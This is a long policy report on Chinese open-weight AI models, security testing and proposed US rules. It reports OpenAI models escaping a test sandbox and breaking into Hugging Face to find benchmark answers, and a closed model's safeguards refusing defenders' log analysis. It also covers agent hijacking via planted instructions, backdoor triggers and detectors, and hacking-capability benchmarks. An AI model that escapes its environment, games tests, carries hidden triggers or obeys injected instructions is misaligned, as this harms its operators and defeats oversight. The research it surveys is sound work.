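In July, OpenAI tested how well its models could hack, with their safeguards turned off. The models included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased one, according to *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026). They escaped from the test environment and broke into Hugging Face to look for answers to the test, a benchmark called ExploitGym (Fortune, 2026).

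According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), a malicious dataset exploited two weaknesses in the software that processes uploads, which let the agents run their own code on one of the company's machines. They then collected credentials for its cloud systems and moved through several internal clusters of computers over a weekend, working from many short-lived sandboxes. Hugging Face detected the intrusion with a monitoring system that uses a language model to sort security alerts.

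The company now had a log of more than 17,000 recorded events, some of them decoys, and wanted AI to help read it. Its security team first tried Claude Opus and Fable, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*. Anthropic's safeguards blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands and malicious code, and the safeguards couldn't tell whether someone was investigating a break-in or planning one.

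The team then ran Zhipu's GLM-5.2 on Hugging Face's own hardware and used it to reconstruct the order of events, extract the technical traces that identify the intruder, work out which credentials the agents had touched, and separate real damage from decoys. Hugging Face says this took hours instead of the usual days. The credentials in the log also never left the company's systems.

Hugging Face has an interest in this debate because it distributes GLM-5.2 and signed the Nvidia letter. But it published its account on 16 July, before either letter and before it knew who had attacked it, and its conclusions were modest. It wrote that the episode was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models" and advised other companies to vet a capable model of their own before they needed one. Brookings goes further, arguing that safeguards on closed models can also harm security by stopping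 people from finding and patching vulnerabilities.

Closed suppliers could prevent some refusals by approving defenders in advance. Uren notes that Anthropic's Glasswing project and OpenAI's Daybreak already give leading security firms access to advanced models for finding flaws. Hugging Face might have avoided the refusals if it had belonged to such a scheme, but it would still have had to send the stolen credentials to another company. Small businesses are unlikely to have approval when they discover an intruder.

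The more serious objection is that attackers get the same models. The Nvidia letter's signatories claim that defenders need abilities comparable to those of attackers and that open models make these abilities widely available. Amodei replied that broad access was at least as likely to favor attackers as defenders. The July attack doesn't settle the disagreement, because it was a single incident and the attackers were closed models without safeguards. Criminals can cheaply strip the safeguards from open models, and the breaches at South Korean banks suggest that some already use them.

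But Amodei mainly objects to developers publishing powerful weights. Once Zhipu has published GLM-5.2, a ban on its use in the United States would take the model away from defenders who obey the law, while attackers would keep their copies. This is the best argument for letting American companies keep using Chinese weights, though it is no reason to welcome the release of the next, more dangerous model.

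Hugging Face needed a model that it could run itself and that would read attack code without refusing. CAISI, the US government's model tester, judged that the Chinese model GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model in the world at its release, so it was the natural choice. But sorting a log may not require the most capable model, and Hugging Face's disclosure doesn't compare GLM-5.2 with an American one. An American open model of similar quality would have offered the same privacy and freedom from refusals.

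### Whether American models could take their place

Almost everyone in this dispute wants better American open models. The start-ups' letter puts "world-leading American open-weight models" ahead of access to foreign ones. The article for the Atlantic Council calls for building "better, safer, more competitive US models", both open and closed. Proposals from Senator Cotton's office would extend the government's ban on DeepSeek to more Chinese models but also "actively nurture an open AI ecosystem" in the United States.

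Cotton, a Republican, expects a ban on government and contractor use to create demand for American alternatives, but the start-ups fear that they would have to pay for closed models until those alternatives arrived. A column in the Washington Examiner warns instead that licensing and liability rules could make American developers stop publishing weights and leave the field to China.

Amazon released the weights of its new model, Ergo, on 1 December 2026 and presented it as an American alternative to Chinese models. On Amazon's own coding test, Ergo passed 65 percent of tasks, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 passed 85 percent at ten times the cost, according to The Rundown AI's *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (December 2026). Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, beat Ergo on two coding tests.

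A company that chose a Chinese model because it was cheap and good enough can now try an American one, Ergo, but a company that wants the strongest open model for programming still has a reason to prefer Kimi. Coding scores are also weak evidence of how well Ergo would summarise support calls, draft contracts or analyse an attack, so each company would have to test it on its own work. Ergo was also released more than four months too late for Hugging Face to use.

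Cursor's maker and Thinking Machines both used a Kimi model to build their own models, so excluding Chinese weights could slow the development of some American replacements. Outside the United States, Ergo is also a foreign model, so an insurer in Milan that replaced Qwen with Ergo would still depend on a foreign developer, in Seattle instead of Hangzhou.

If American open models become as good and as cheap as Chinese ones, companies will have little reason to use the Chinese models and will lose little from a ban. That would mostly resolve the worry about relying on developers who answer to Beijing, but it would do nothing about misuse, because a criminal can download Ergo too.

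## The case for one safety test for every model

Some people want to test every capable model for the same dangers, wherever it comes from. Just Security's article against a ban on Chinese models names three dangers: help with cyberattacks, help with biological weapons, and loss of human control, in which a model acts against its operators' wishes and they can't stop it. Companies could sell any model that passed, but would have to withdraw it if later tests revealed a flaw.

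Leading American laboratories say they want something similar. OpenAI asked Congress for mandatory national rules, including evaluation before deployment (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*). Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, proposed an industry body modelled on the one that regulates American stockbrokers. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, points out that the big laboratories are warning of risk just as cheaper Chinese models reduce their commercial advantage, though a common test would also bind those laboratories.

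### Four versions of the proposal

The strictest version in Congress is a 2025 bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, which would create a compulsory testing programme at the Energy Department. Developers that didn't comply could not deploy an advanced model, even by publishing its weights, and would face fines starting at $1 million a day, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. Deployment would depend on taking part in the programme, so a developer that cooperated and received a worrying report might still be free to release its model. The White House also considered mandatory reviews before choosing voluntary ones, in which developers can submit a model up to 30 days before release (Roll Call's *Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI* (2026)).

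A second Just Security article proposes starting with voluntary standards from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency that houses CAISI. The precedent is a NIST guide to protecting sensitive government information, which began as advice and is now a condition of defence contracts. Cloud companies and large customers would adopt the AI standards first, and federal buyers would follow. The plan needs no new law or help from Moonshot, because it puts pressure on American companies that host or buy Moonshot's model. The article estimates that regular testing at CAISI would cost about $60 million a year.

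These standards would be less neutral than they sound. They would apply to American and foreign models alike, but one criterion, ideological alignment with a foreign adversary, was written with Chinese models in mind. The article's prediction that no Chinese model would come close to passing may also be too confident. When CAISI tried publicly known hijacking attacks on agents running Zhipu's GLM-5.2, none succeeded, although the model resisted determined testers less well than closed American models did.

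The Great American AI Act, a House discussion draft, relies on audits. CAISI would write voluntary standards and license independent auditors to examine large developers (Office of Lori Trahan, *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)*). In July, Trahan and Jay Obernolte introduced the part on advanced models as a separate bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (US House of Representatives, 2026). The bill was still in committee in September (LegiScan, *US HB9925*) and lapses on 3 January unless Congress passes it.

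The FRONTIER Act covers any developer, foreign or American, that does business in the country and has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations. It doesn't require approval before release, but every such developer must publish its risk assessments. Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years must also hire a licensed auditor to judge whether their safety measures are adequate, meaning that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. About five companies meet both thresholds, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*. A start-up like Moonshot could well fall below both and not need an audit. King, of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, supports the bill and prefers auditors to technical standards fixed in law because good practice keeps changing.

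Anthropic's proposal, which Dario Amodei published in July 2026, would require testing before release for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. It would exempt weaker models built by start-ups and universities. It doesn't specify who should do the testing or what score a model would need.

### Anthropic's other two measures

In Anthropic's statement, Amodei's main fear is that an authoritarian government will build more powerful AI than the United States and use it for military dominance or repression. His second fear is that someone will use a powerful model for a cyberattack or a biological attack, or that the model will have serious alignment problems, meaning it pursues goals its developers didn't intend. He argues that barring American businesses from using Chinese weights would do nothing about either, since the likely attackers are not legitimate American businesses. Testing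 addresses the second fear, and he wants tighter controls on chips and a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation to address the first.

Just Security calls the distillation measure an "indirect way of eliminating" Anthropic's main open-source competitors. It expects that the government would approve open models from companies such as Mistral and Nvidia, and use unproven accusations of copying to ban Chinese ones. It argues that a company with a real complaint should go to the International Trade Commission, an American agency that can bar imports that infringe patents, copyrights or trade secrets. That option may cover fewer cases than it seems to, because a model's answers probably aren't copyrighted.

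Amodei answers that protecting American AI companies has never been his goal and that published weights matter far less than a hostile state's backing. The most dangerous Chinese model might be one that only the army ever sees. He writes that distillation lets Chinese developers come within a few months of the American frontier with far fewer chips.

The charge is overstated, since the statement proposes no ban on distilled models. But it calls for unspecified "policy interventions", and the sanctions the Treasury has threatened could drive K3 off American clouds even if K3 passed every safety test, which would benefit Anthropic. The law firm Mishcon de Reya, in *Examining Anthropic's proposals for regulating open AI models*, calls the company's position defensible in principle but notes its commercial interest. Anthropic could answer the charge more fully by saying that a distilled model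 that passes the test should stay on sale while the government pursues its developer for fraud.

### Ability or access

A safety test could measure what a model is able to do or what a member of the public can get it to do, and the two measures can rank the same models in opposite orders. In their joint assessment of Kimi K3, CAISI (2026) and its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute (AISI), switched off the safeguards on closed American models to measure their full hacking ability. K3 scored well below the best of them, so those American models would fail a limit on ability before K3 did. But the public versions of the American models have their safeguards on, while K3's did not stop it from attempting attacks when the testers asked. If the limit applied to what the public can get a model to do, K3 could fail while a more capable closed model passed.

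Measuring access makes more sense for preventing misuse, because criminals can only use abilities they can access. But for an open model, the tester has to assume that someone will remove the safeguards. Any developer that publishes weights, whether Amazon or Moonshot, would therefore face a harder test. The rule would be neutral about origin but would favour closed models over open ones, which many signatories of the Nvidia letter would strongly resist. Amodei says testing should settle how much extra risk open weights carry, and he mentions research on training methods that might make them safer.

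Avijit Ghosh, a policy researcher at Hugging Face, makes a different objection in Hall, *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety*. He thinks safety increasingly depends on the system around a model, including what an agent has permission to do and whether it runs in an isolated environment. This is a good reason to test a company's product as well as the model inside it. Testing the product helps less against attackers, who set up the surrounding system themselves.

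### Proof without the developer

Chinese developers have published very little of the evidence that a safety test would need. The research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models that nine Chinese companies released between 2021 and mid-September 2026. It found published safety results for 31, and only nine had results by launch day, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026). The companies may have run tests privately, and many of the models were probably too weak to need testing. Still, a common test that treated missing evidence as a failure would come close to a ban on Chinese models, while one that ignored missing evidence would let developers avoid scrutiny by publishing nothing.

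Much of the evidence can come from other people, because anyone with the weights can test them.

| Question | Government tester | Host | Company using the model | What the developer's records would add |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can the model help with hacking or biological weapons? | Yes, with specialist staff and secret test questions | Hacking, roughly; biology, hardly | Hardly | Earlier results, and whether training aimed at these abilities |
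| Does it refuse dangerous requests, and how easily can someone remove the refusals? | Yes | Yes | Yes, for its own copy | How the developer trained the refusals |
| Can an attacker hijack an agent built on it? | In standard tests | In standard tests | In its own product | Attacks the developer already knows about |
| Does it act against instructions? | In staged tasks | In staged tasks, and in customers' traffic where contracts allow | In its own logs | What training rewarded, and incidents during internal use |
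| Does it contain a hidden trigger for harmful behaviour? | Can find some, but can't rule one out | The same | Hardly | The training data, and who was able to change it |

The government tester is best placed to assess catastrophic misuse. It can use classified knowledge of weapons, which no host should have, and can fine-tune the weights to remove the model's refusals and see what it does without them. CAISI's hijacking tests on GLM-5.2 also filled a gap, since Zhipu had reported no such results. But a failed attempt to get dangerous help from a model is weaker evidence than a successful one, because a more skilled person might succeed later.

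The tests in the last two rows depend most on the developer's help. A model might behave well in a staged task because it recognises the test, and a tester who doesn't know a trigger phrase can't try every possible one. The training data and records of how the model behaved when the developer's own staff used it would help with both problems. The FRONTIER Act would give auditors of the largest developers access to such records, as well as to staff and systems, and require those auditors to report anything they couldn't examine. An auditor assessing K3 without Moonshot's help would have to list nearly all of this material as unexamined.

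A workable rule would therefore divide the responsibilities. CAISI could test the abilities of the most capable models, hosts could be allowed to sell only models that pass, and companies could test their own products. All the hosts of K3 start from the same file, so one government test could cover them all, though compressed or altered versions would need separate checks. Some questions can't be answered without the developer's records. When those are missing, the government could require a wider safety margin or keep the model out of power stations and hospitals. Otherwise developers could avoid part of the test by withholding their records, and American developers would be examined more fully than Chinese ones.

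### Seven days in July

The K3 assessment shows how quickly a government can test a model. Moonshot launched K3 through its own app and API on 16 July 2026 and promised the weights by 27 July. CAISI and AISI published their results on 23 July, a week after the launch and four days before the weights came out. Clark (2026) reported in *Import AI 465* that AISI had planned to include K3 in its usual comparison of open and closed models only once the weights were public.

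CAISI had been equally fast before. Just Security's article on standards, whose author led AI diplomacy at the State Department, reports that CAISI tested DeepSeek-R1 within a week of its release, but that the results then stayed inside the Commerce Department for months because its leaders couldn't decide what to do with them.

The speed of the assessment limited its coverage. CAISI called it preliminary and tested only cyber abilities, so it provides no evidence on biological weapons or loss of control. The way Moonshot hosted the model limited which tests the institutes could run. K3's overall score comes from one benchmark of 41 tasks, and the other main test was ten attempts to attack one simulated company network. Outsiders couldn't modify the model before 27 July, as Axios noted in *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026), so nobody outside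 Moonshot could check what a copy fine-tuned for hacking would do. A week is enough for an early warning about one danger, but a full test for market access would take longer.

Moonshot also chose to leave a gap between launching the model and publishing its weights. Another developer could publish the weights on launch day, and then every outside test would come too late to stop the release.

### If a model fails after release

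If K3 failed a test now, the government could tell American hosts to stop selling it and hubs to remove it, and companies would have to replace it in their products. Criminals and foreign companies would keep their copies.

The FRONTIER Act shows how hard even the domestic part is to draft. It would let the Commerce Secretary suspend a developer's deployment of a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk", a much higher standard than failing a test. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one 90, with renewals if the Secretary again found such a risk. If the developer asked for a hearing, the Secretary would have to show adequate evidence, whereas an affirmative safety requirement would put the burden of proof on the developer.

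An order would automatically cover fine-tuned, compressed and merged versions, which closes the renaming loophole on paper. But it would bind only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and anyone who knew of the order and acted "in concert or participation" with them. That would probably include a host that shares its K3 revenue with Moonshot, but probably not a company with no link to Zhipu that runs its own copy of GLM-5.2 under the MIT licence. The order would take effect only once the department had served it on the developer, which for Moonshot means serving it in China. Violations could bring fines of $10 million a day and up to ten years in prison, which would worry an American host far more than a laboratory in Beijing.

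### Equal treatment in trade law

World Trade Organization (WTO) rules generally require members to treat imported products no worse than similar domestic ones, and to avoid technical regulations that restrict trade more than necessary. A test with the same pass mark for Ergo and K3 is much easier to defend under both rules than a ban on K3. Just Security calls it "a smokescreen for protectionism" to declare Chinese open models too risky and American ones safe. China could hardly object to screening itself, because it screens models from both foreign and Chinese developers.

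The legal protection is uncertain, however. Nobody has settled whether a free download is a good or a service, and for services the duty of equal treatment covers only the sectors a country has agreed to open. The United States would also invoke the national security exception. Even if China won a case, Washington could block the ruling by appealing, because the WTO's appeals body has been unable to hear appeals since 2019. Equal treatment probably matters more for persuading allies, who would find it easier to join restrictions based on published tests, especially tests they had helped to run.

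A test can also discriminate against foreign models without mentioning origin. If developers had to submit training records to pass, China could argue that the United States had written the rule to exclude companies that can't give such records to a foreign government. A test based on the weights would be less open to that complaint.

Amodei writes that testing would have to be global to be effective, and he thinks China might agree because it has its own reasons to fear biological weapons. Just Security suggests a neutral international agency whose results every government would accept. The Great American AI Act would instead build a coalition of like-minded governments to promote AI standards. Lori Trahan's office notes that China could not join unless the US Trade Representative certified that it complied with WTO rules.

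## Does running the model on domestic servers remove the danger?

Running a Chinese model on domestic servers, as Airbnb does, keeps prompts away from the developer and prevents the developer from changing the model or switching it off. But data stays in the country only if nothing running on those servers sends it out. An AI agent, meaning a model that can use tools such as email or a web browser, could forward a customer's file from a server in the United States as easily as from one in China.

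Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) warns that the download can also contain malware that runs as soon as someone loads the model. Scans like those on Hugging Face can detect this malware, but they do not show what the model learned in training.

A model's learned behaviour is in its weights, so running it on domestic servers doesn't remove that behaviour. CAISI ran DeepSeek's and Zhipu's models on its own servers, and the American security company CrowdStrike tested DeepSeek's raw weights, so filters in the developers' apps can't explain what either of them found.

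### Political content

In September 2025 CAISI reported that DeepSeek's models echoed four times as many inaccurate and misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as American models. The test used 190 questions on Chinese history and politics, in English and Chinese, according to the security news site iHLS. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* puts DeepSeek's rates at about 5 percent in English and 12 percent in Chinese, against 2 to 3 percent for the American models. DeepSeek's English rate was low even though the questions were chosen to provoke such answers.

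Language made an even bigger difference to Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking. CAISI found that it agreed with about 26 percent of the Party's talking points in Chinese, 7 percent in English, and hardly any in Spanish or Arabic. CAISI had expanded its set of questions, so these scores aren't comparable with the earlier ones. In Chinese, K2 Thinking was only about as censored as a DeepSeek model released five months earlier, which doesn't fit Just Security's claim that this alignment is deepening with every new Chinese model.

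When Estonia's foreign intelligence service asked DeepSeek about Russia's attack on Ukraine, about 80 percent of the answer consisted of China's official positions, although the question hadn't mentioned China. DeepSeek described the civilian deaths in Bucha but declined to answer whether Russia had committed crimes there. When asked whether Estonia's foreign ministry had ever criticised China, it praised relations between the two countries and mentioned no criticism. Its answers about older events, such as Estonia's independence in 1991, were fairly neutral.

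These examples suggest that the distortion extends well beyond Tiananmen and Tibet. But the Estonian Foreign Intelligence Service's *Chinese artificial intelligence distorts perceptions* presents selected conversations and gives no overall rate of distortion. It also doesn't specify whether the staff used DeepSeek's app or a local copy of the model, so some of the refusals may have come from the app's filters.

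American models have a milder form of the same problem. Osmonbekov (2026) reports in *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’ finds that AI models can’t hallucinate* that GPT-4o and Claude Opus also gave more Beijing-friendly answers in Chinese than in English. One likely reason is that censors have already filtered much of the Chinese text available for training.

There is strong evidence that several Chinese models repeat official positions. How much this matters depends on what the model is used for. Few Airbnb guests ask a support assistant about Taiwan, but a search engine or a school's homework helper would get such questions regularly. A bank might have a less obvious problem if it asked the model to assess the Chinese property market.

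### Instructions hidden in what a model reads

An agent that handles someone's email reads messages from strangers. An attacker can put an instruction in one of those messages, and the agent may follow it as if it came from the user. Security researchers call this agent hijacking, or indirect prompt injection.

CAISI measures this risk by giving agents ordinary office tasks in a simulated workplace and planting malicious instructions in the data. In the 2025 comparison, agents built on R1-0528, the most secure of the three DeepSeek models, were on average 12 times more likely to follow such instructions than the leading American models. Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns* reports that attempts to make DeepSeek V3.1 send phishing emails succeeded 48 percent of the time, while the best American model sent none. According to TechRepublic,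 attacks meant to steal two-factor login codes worked 37 percent of the time on DeepSeek and 4 percent on the American models.

Zhipu's GLM-5.2 did far better in July 2026. For CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), testers placed 31 public attacks in emails, calendar entries and documents. For each model and malicious task, they picked the attack that worked best and tried it in new scenarios. None of these attacks hijacked GLM-5.2. The testers also used an automated system that kept searching for attacks tailored to each model. GLM-5.2 appeared to resist this system for longer than other open models but not as long as the closed American ones, although this test covered only one malicious task.

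The comparison wasn't quite like for like, because CAISI tested the American models with their suppliers' filters on, as the public gets them, and the Chinese models without any, as a company would first run them on its own servers. A company that added its own filters might close part of the gap.

CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes a contest in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack 13 leading models. They hijacked every model at least once, though some far more often than others. In earlier work, CAISI found that a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that resisted known attacks did much worse against new attacks designed for it.

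The evidence against DeepSeek's 2025 models is therefore strong, but it's weak evidence about Chinese models in general. A company choosing a model for an email agent would learn more from a current test of that model than from the country where it was developed.

### Insecure code

In *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), CrowdStrike tested whether politically sensitive words affect the code that DeepSeek-R1 writes. It combined 50 programming tasks with different statements about who the code was for, such as a financial institution, a company in Taiwan or an organisation run by Uyghurs. These details were irrelevant to the tasks.

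The researchers sent 121 versions of each task, five times each, for a total of 30,250 prompts. A second language model then graded the code. A human reviewer checked 85 of the answers and found that the grader was 91 percent accurate at spotting vulnerable code.

With no added details in the prompt, R1 wrote vulnerable code 19 percent of the time, which CrowdStrike considered a good result for a model of its generation. When the prompt said the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet, the rate rose to 27.2 percent. That is a relative increase of about 43 percent, which CrowdStrike rounds up to "almost 50%".

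The Tibet figure is probably a little inflated. Each version of the prompt produced only 250 answers, so chance could easily move a rate by five points, and the most striking of 121 results is likely partly due to luck. CrowdStrike's broader and more reliable finding is that code was significantly less secure when prompts mentioned Tibet, Uyghurs or Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China. R1 also refused 45 percent of the requests to write code for Falun Gong, sometimes after planning the task in detail.

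CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained R1 to write insecure code. It suggests that training the model to adhere to Party values made it associate these names with something bad, and that this association then affected unrelated work. Researchers have seen similar effects in other models and call them emergent misalignment. CrowdStrike didn't test this explanation.

Another possible explanation is more ordinary: almost any change to a prompt can affect the code. *The Language of Security* (2026) notes that earlier studies found the way people ask for code can matter as much as which model they use, and *Minimal Prompt Perturbations Lead to Code Vulnerabilities* (2026) makes a similar point about tiny changes in wording. This alone wouldn't explain why the effect appeared around subjects that Beijing censors. But some of the flaws were crude. In one example R1 produced invalid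 code, and in another it left a website's administration page open to anyone. A saboteur would probably want flaws that survived a quick review, so these seem more likely to be a side effect of training than deliberate.

*What's in America's Code?* (2026), by the consulting firm Booz Allen, tested a more practical case, in which the user appears to work for the American government. It compared four Chinese models with Claude Opus 4.6 in more than 2,800 trials. When the prompt mentioned a US government agency, Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder scored 130 percent worse on vulnerabilities, two other Chinese models got slightly worse, Kimi K2.5 didn't change, and Claude's code became 18 percent safer.

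The Qwen result is alarming if it holds up, because a defence contractor would naturally mention its customer in a prompt. But the published report gives no margins of error, and a single American model can't show how much American models vary. Booz Allen found no proof that anyone introduced the flaws deliberately. The firm does a great deal of government work and promotes its ability to test foreign models, so an independent repeat would be useful.

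American models also write a lot of insecure code. *Usability as a Weapon* (2026) compared DeepSeek-V3.2 with GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash. DeepSeek was the weakest at first, writing secure code in only 37 of 75 cases, but the gap disappeared when prompts pushed the models hard to trade security for ease of use.

### Deliberately planted behaviour

A backdoor is a behaviour that someone trains into a model and that appears only in response to a trigger, such as a phrase, a date or a certain kind of user. Without the trigger, the model works normally.

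Reading the weights won't expose a backdoor, because training spreads it across numbers that the model also uses for everything else. Testers are also unlikely to find the trigger by chance, since a vocabulary of 100,000 word fragments, for example, allows 10^15 phrases of just three fragments. Checking the model's answers may not reveal the backdoor either. *SilentCall* (2026) describes an agent that gave users the same reply with or without the trigger, but also sent login credentials to an outsider when the trigger was present.

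Microsoft has built a scanner to detect backdoors in models. Models tend to memorise the examples used to plant a backdoor, so the scanner extracts memorised text and searches it for phrases that abruptly change the model's behaviour. It caught 36 of 41 backdoored models and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026).

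The scanner works best when the trigger always produces the same output. A backdoor that makes a model write subtly insecure code has no fixed output, so it is harder to find, and it is the kind a software company has most reason to fear. The scanner was tested on models with up to 14 billion parameters, and Kimi K3 has 200 times as many.

Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, tried a method that doesn't depend on memorised text. They trained a trusted model to imitate the suspect model's internal activity on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. The copy learned the suspect model's normal behaviour but not the hidden one, so the two models diverged on prompts close to the trigger. The researchers could then identify the hidden behaviour by reading the prompts where the models differed most.

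They also applied the method to Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B, without telling the detector to look for censorship. Politically sensitive prompts ranked much higher on the list than they would have by chance. This is encouraging, but the researchers had deliberately included some prompts related to the triggers they sought among their 5,180 test prompts. A real auditor, not knowing the triggers, would need a collection broad enough to include such prompts by chance.

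Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, identified part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors tested, without running the models. However, the models were tiny by current standards, and an attacker who knew the detection rule could defeat it.

Nobody has publicly shown a planted backdoor in a major Chinese model. Albergotti (2026), in *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows*, writes that no solid evidence has ever supported the fear, and Shopifreaks' *No security backdoor has been publicly documented in a major Chinese AI* (2026) repeats the same conclusion from the news site Rest of World. This is only mildly reassuring, because no published scanner has been shown to work on models of this size. But a developer that planted a backdoor would give the evidence to everyone who downloaded the file, and they could keep studying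 it for years with better tools. If they found the backdoor, the developer could lose most of its foreign customers.

People other than the original developer can also plant backdoors in a model. zxsimon's *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models* reports that the trading firm Jane Street used about 20,000 hours of chip time to put backdoors into three copies of DeepSeek-V3 for a public puzzle. At $2 an hour, that would cost about $40,000. A criminal could do the same to an American model and upload the result as a helpful derivative. Someone could also plant a backdoor in a domestic developer's model by adding poisoned examples to its training data. The developer's nationality still matters, because the Chinese government could order a Chinese company to cooperate and keep quiet.

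### What fine-tuning and limited permissions can do

The House Homeland Security Committee warns that products built on Chinese models carry "the original model's training and behavior". Two distillation experiments gave conflicting evidence on whether this happens. In one, the American company CTGT trained a new model on answers from DeepSeek V4 Flash and compared the two on 152 pairs of prompts. Albergotti reports that the new model didn't inherit the DeepSeek model's censorship. For example, it acknowledged evidence that China had held Uyghurs in internment camps, which the DeepSeek model had denied.

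However, CrowdStrike found that a version of Meta's Llama that DeepSeek had trained on R1's answers was often even more sensitive to political words than R1. The choice of training examples may explain the difference, since CTGT designed its model for financial work. A company can't assume retraining has removed a behaviour until it has tested the new model. Retraining can also add censorship. China Media Project's *Guided Intelligence* cites Chinese models adapted in India, Malaysia and the United Arab Emirates to suppress human-rights content.

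| Risk | What further training can change | What the company running the model can do |
|---|---|---|
| Political content | It can remove censorship or add more | Test the questions its users are likely to ask, in every language they use |
| Hidden instructions | It may improve resistance, but could also weaken it | Limit the agent's tools and data, and require approval for risky actions |
| Insecure code | The effect is unpredictable | Review and scan all code, and test prompts that mention real customers |
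| Planted behaviour | Ordinary safety training is unreliable; specialised methods have removed some backdoors in experiments | Block unnecessary internet access, and check every action the agent tries to take |

Limiting permissions is the most dependable of these measures, because it works even when nobody knows what is wrong with the model. An agent that can read invoices but can't send email won't send phishing messages, whether an attacker hijacked it or its developer planted a trigger. *SilentCall* recommends separate software that inspects an agent's actions as it works, which could catch a theft that the agent leaves out of its reply.

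CISA's *Joint Guidance on Deploying AI Systems Securely* (2024), which the NSA wrote with agencies from five countries, already covers AI systems that an organisation gets from outside. A company following it would need to secure a model whether it was American or Chinese.

CrowdStrike warns that general benchmarks aren't enough and advises companies to test an agent in the setting where it will work. A contractor could run the same programming tasks with and without its government customer's name and compare the results, much as Booz Allen did. This test takes little effort and would catch an effect as large as the one reported for Qwen3-Coder, but it would probably miss a backdoor with an unknown trigger.

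Some AI systems, such as a coding agent that can change a bank's live systems, need broad access to be useful, and their mistakes can do damage before anyone reviews them. For such work, a company has good reason to pay more for a model whose developer it can question and, if necessary, sue.

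## How capable are the released models, and who checks them before release?

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it described as the first AI model that could build sophisticated exploits on its own. An exploit is code that uses a flaw in a program to make the program do something its owner never intended. Anthropic gave the model only to trusted defenders, who found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. On 28 August Zhipu published the weights of GLM-5.3. In Anthropic's tests, GLM-5.3 built working exploits in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56 (Blanco, 2026, *GLM-5.3*).

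Anthropic's restriction therefore gave defenders four to five months to find and repair flaws before criminals had similar tools. A law requiring the same restriction would have given them no more time. Once those months had passed, restricting the closed model still inconvenienced its lawful users but no longer kept the ability from anyone who could run the open one. KIberblick's *GLM-5.3* (2026) puts the minimum memory for running the open model at 217 gigabytes. Two rented H200 chips would be enough, at about $6 an hour.

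### Measuring the gap

CAISI and AISI, the American and British government testers, measure how many months open models trail closed ones. They give both kinds of model the same tasks, then find when the best closed models first did as well as the open one. CAISI combines the results of several tests on one scale, on which a lead of 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. If one model solves half the tasks of a given difficulty, a model with 400 more points would solve about 91 percent of them.

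CAISI estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the American frontier. GLM-5.2, whose weights came out in June 2026, was closer. CAISI found it similar in overall ability to GPT-5.2, released six months earlier, and similar in cyber ability to Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier.

Britain's AISI concentrated on hacking. For *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, it gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks. The easiest tasks would suit someone with a technical background but little security experience, and the hardest would normally need a specialist with more than ten years' experience. GLM-5.2 matched the best closed models released four months before it, and V4 Pro matched one released five months before it.

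A longer test, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a company network of about 20 machines. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got as far on average as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. V4 Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not among the best models at hacking. Open models from the first nine months of 2025 had trailed by six to ten months in AISI's internal tests, so the gap seems to have narrowed.

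In July, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of the same network attack on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the best American models, according to the joint assessment by CAISI and AISI. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. But the simulated network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so the result applies more to small, badly protected companies than to a well-run bank.

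K3 did less well on ExploitBench, a public test built on 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Each model receives a flawed version of V8 and the patch that fixes it, and scores higher the more control its exploit gains. The highest level is arbitrary code execution, which lets attackers run any code they like. K3 never reached it, while the best closed models reached it on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

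GLM-5.3 reached that level a month later. Japan's AI safety institute found that it achieved arbitrary code execution on seven flaws and scored 52 percent overall, compared with 21 percent for GLM-5.2, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). Running all 41 tasks cost about $680. The exploits worked against V8 on its own, without the further barriers of a real browser.

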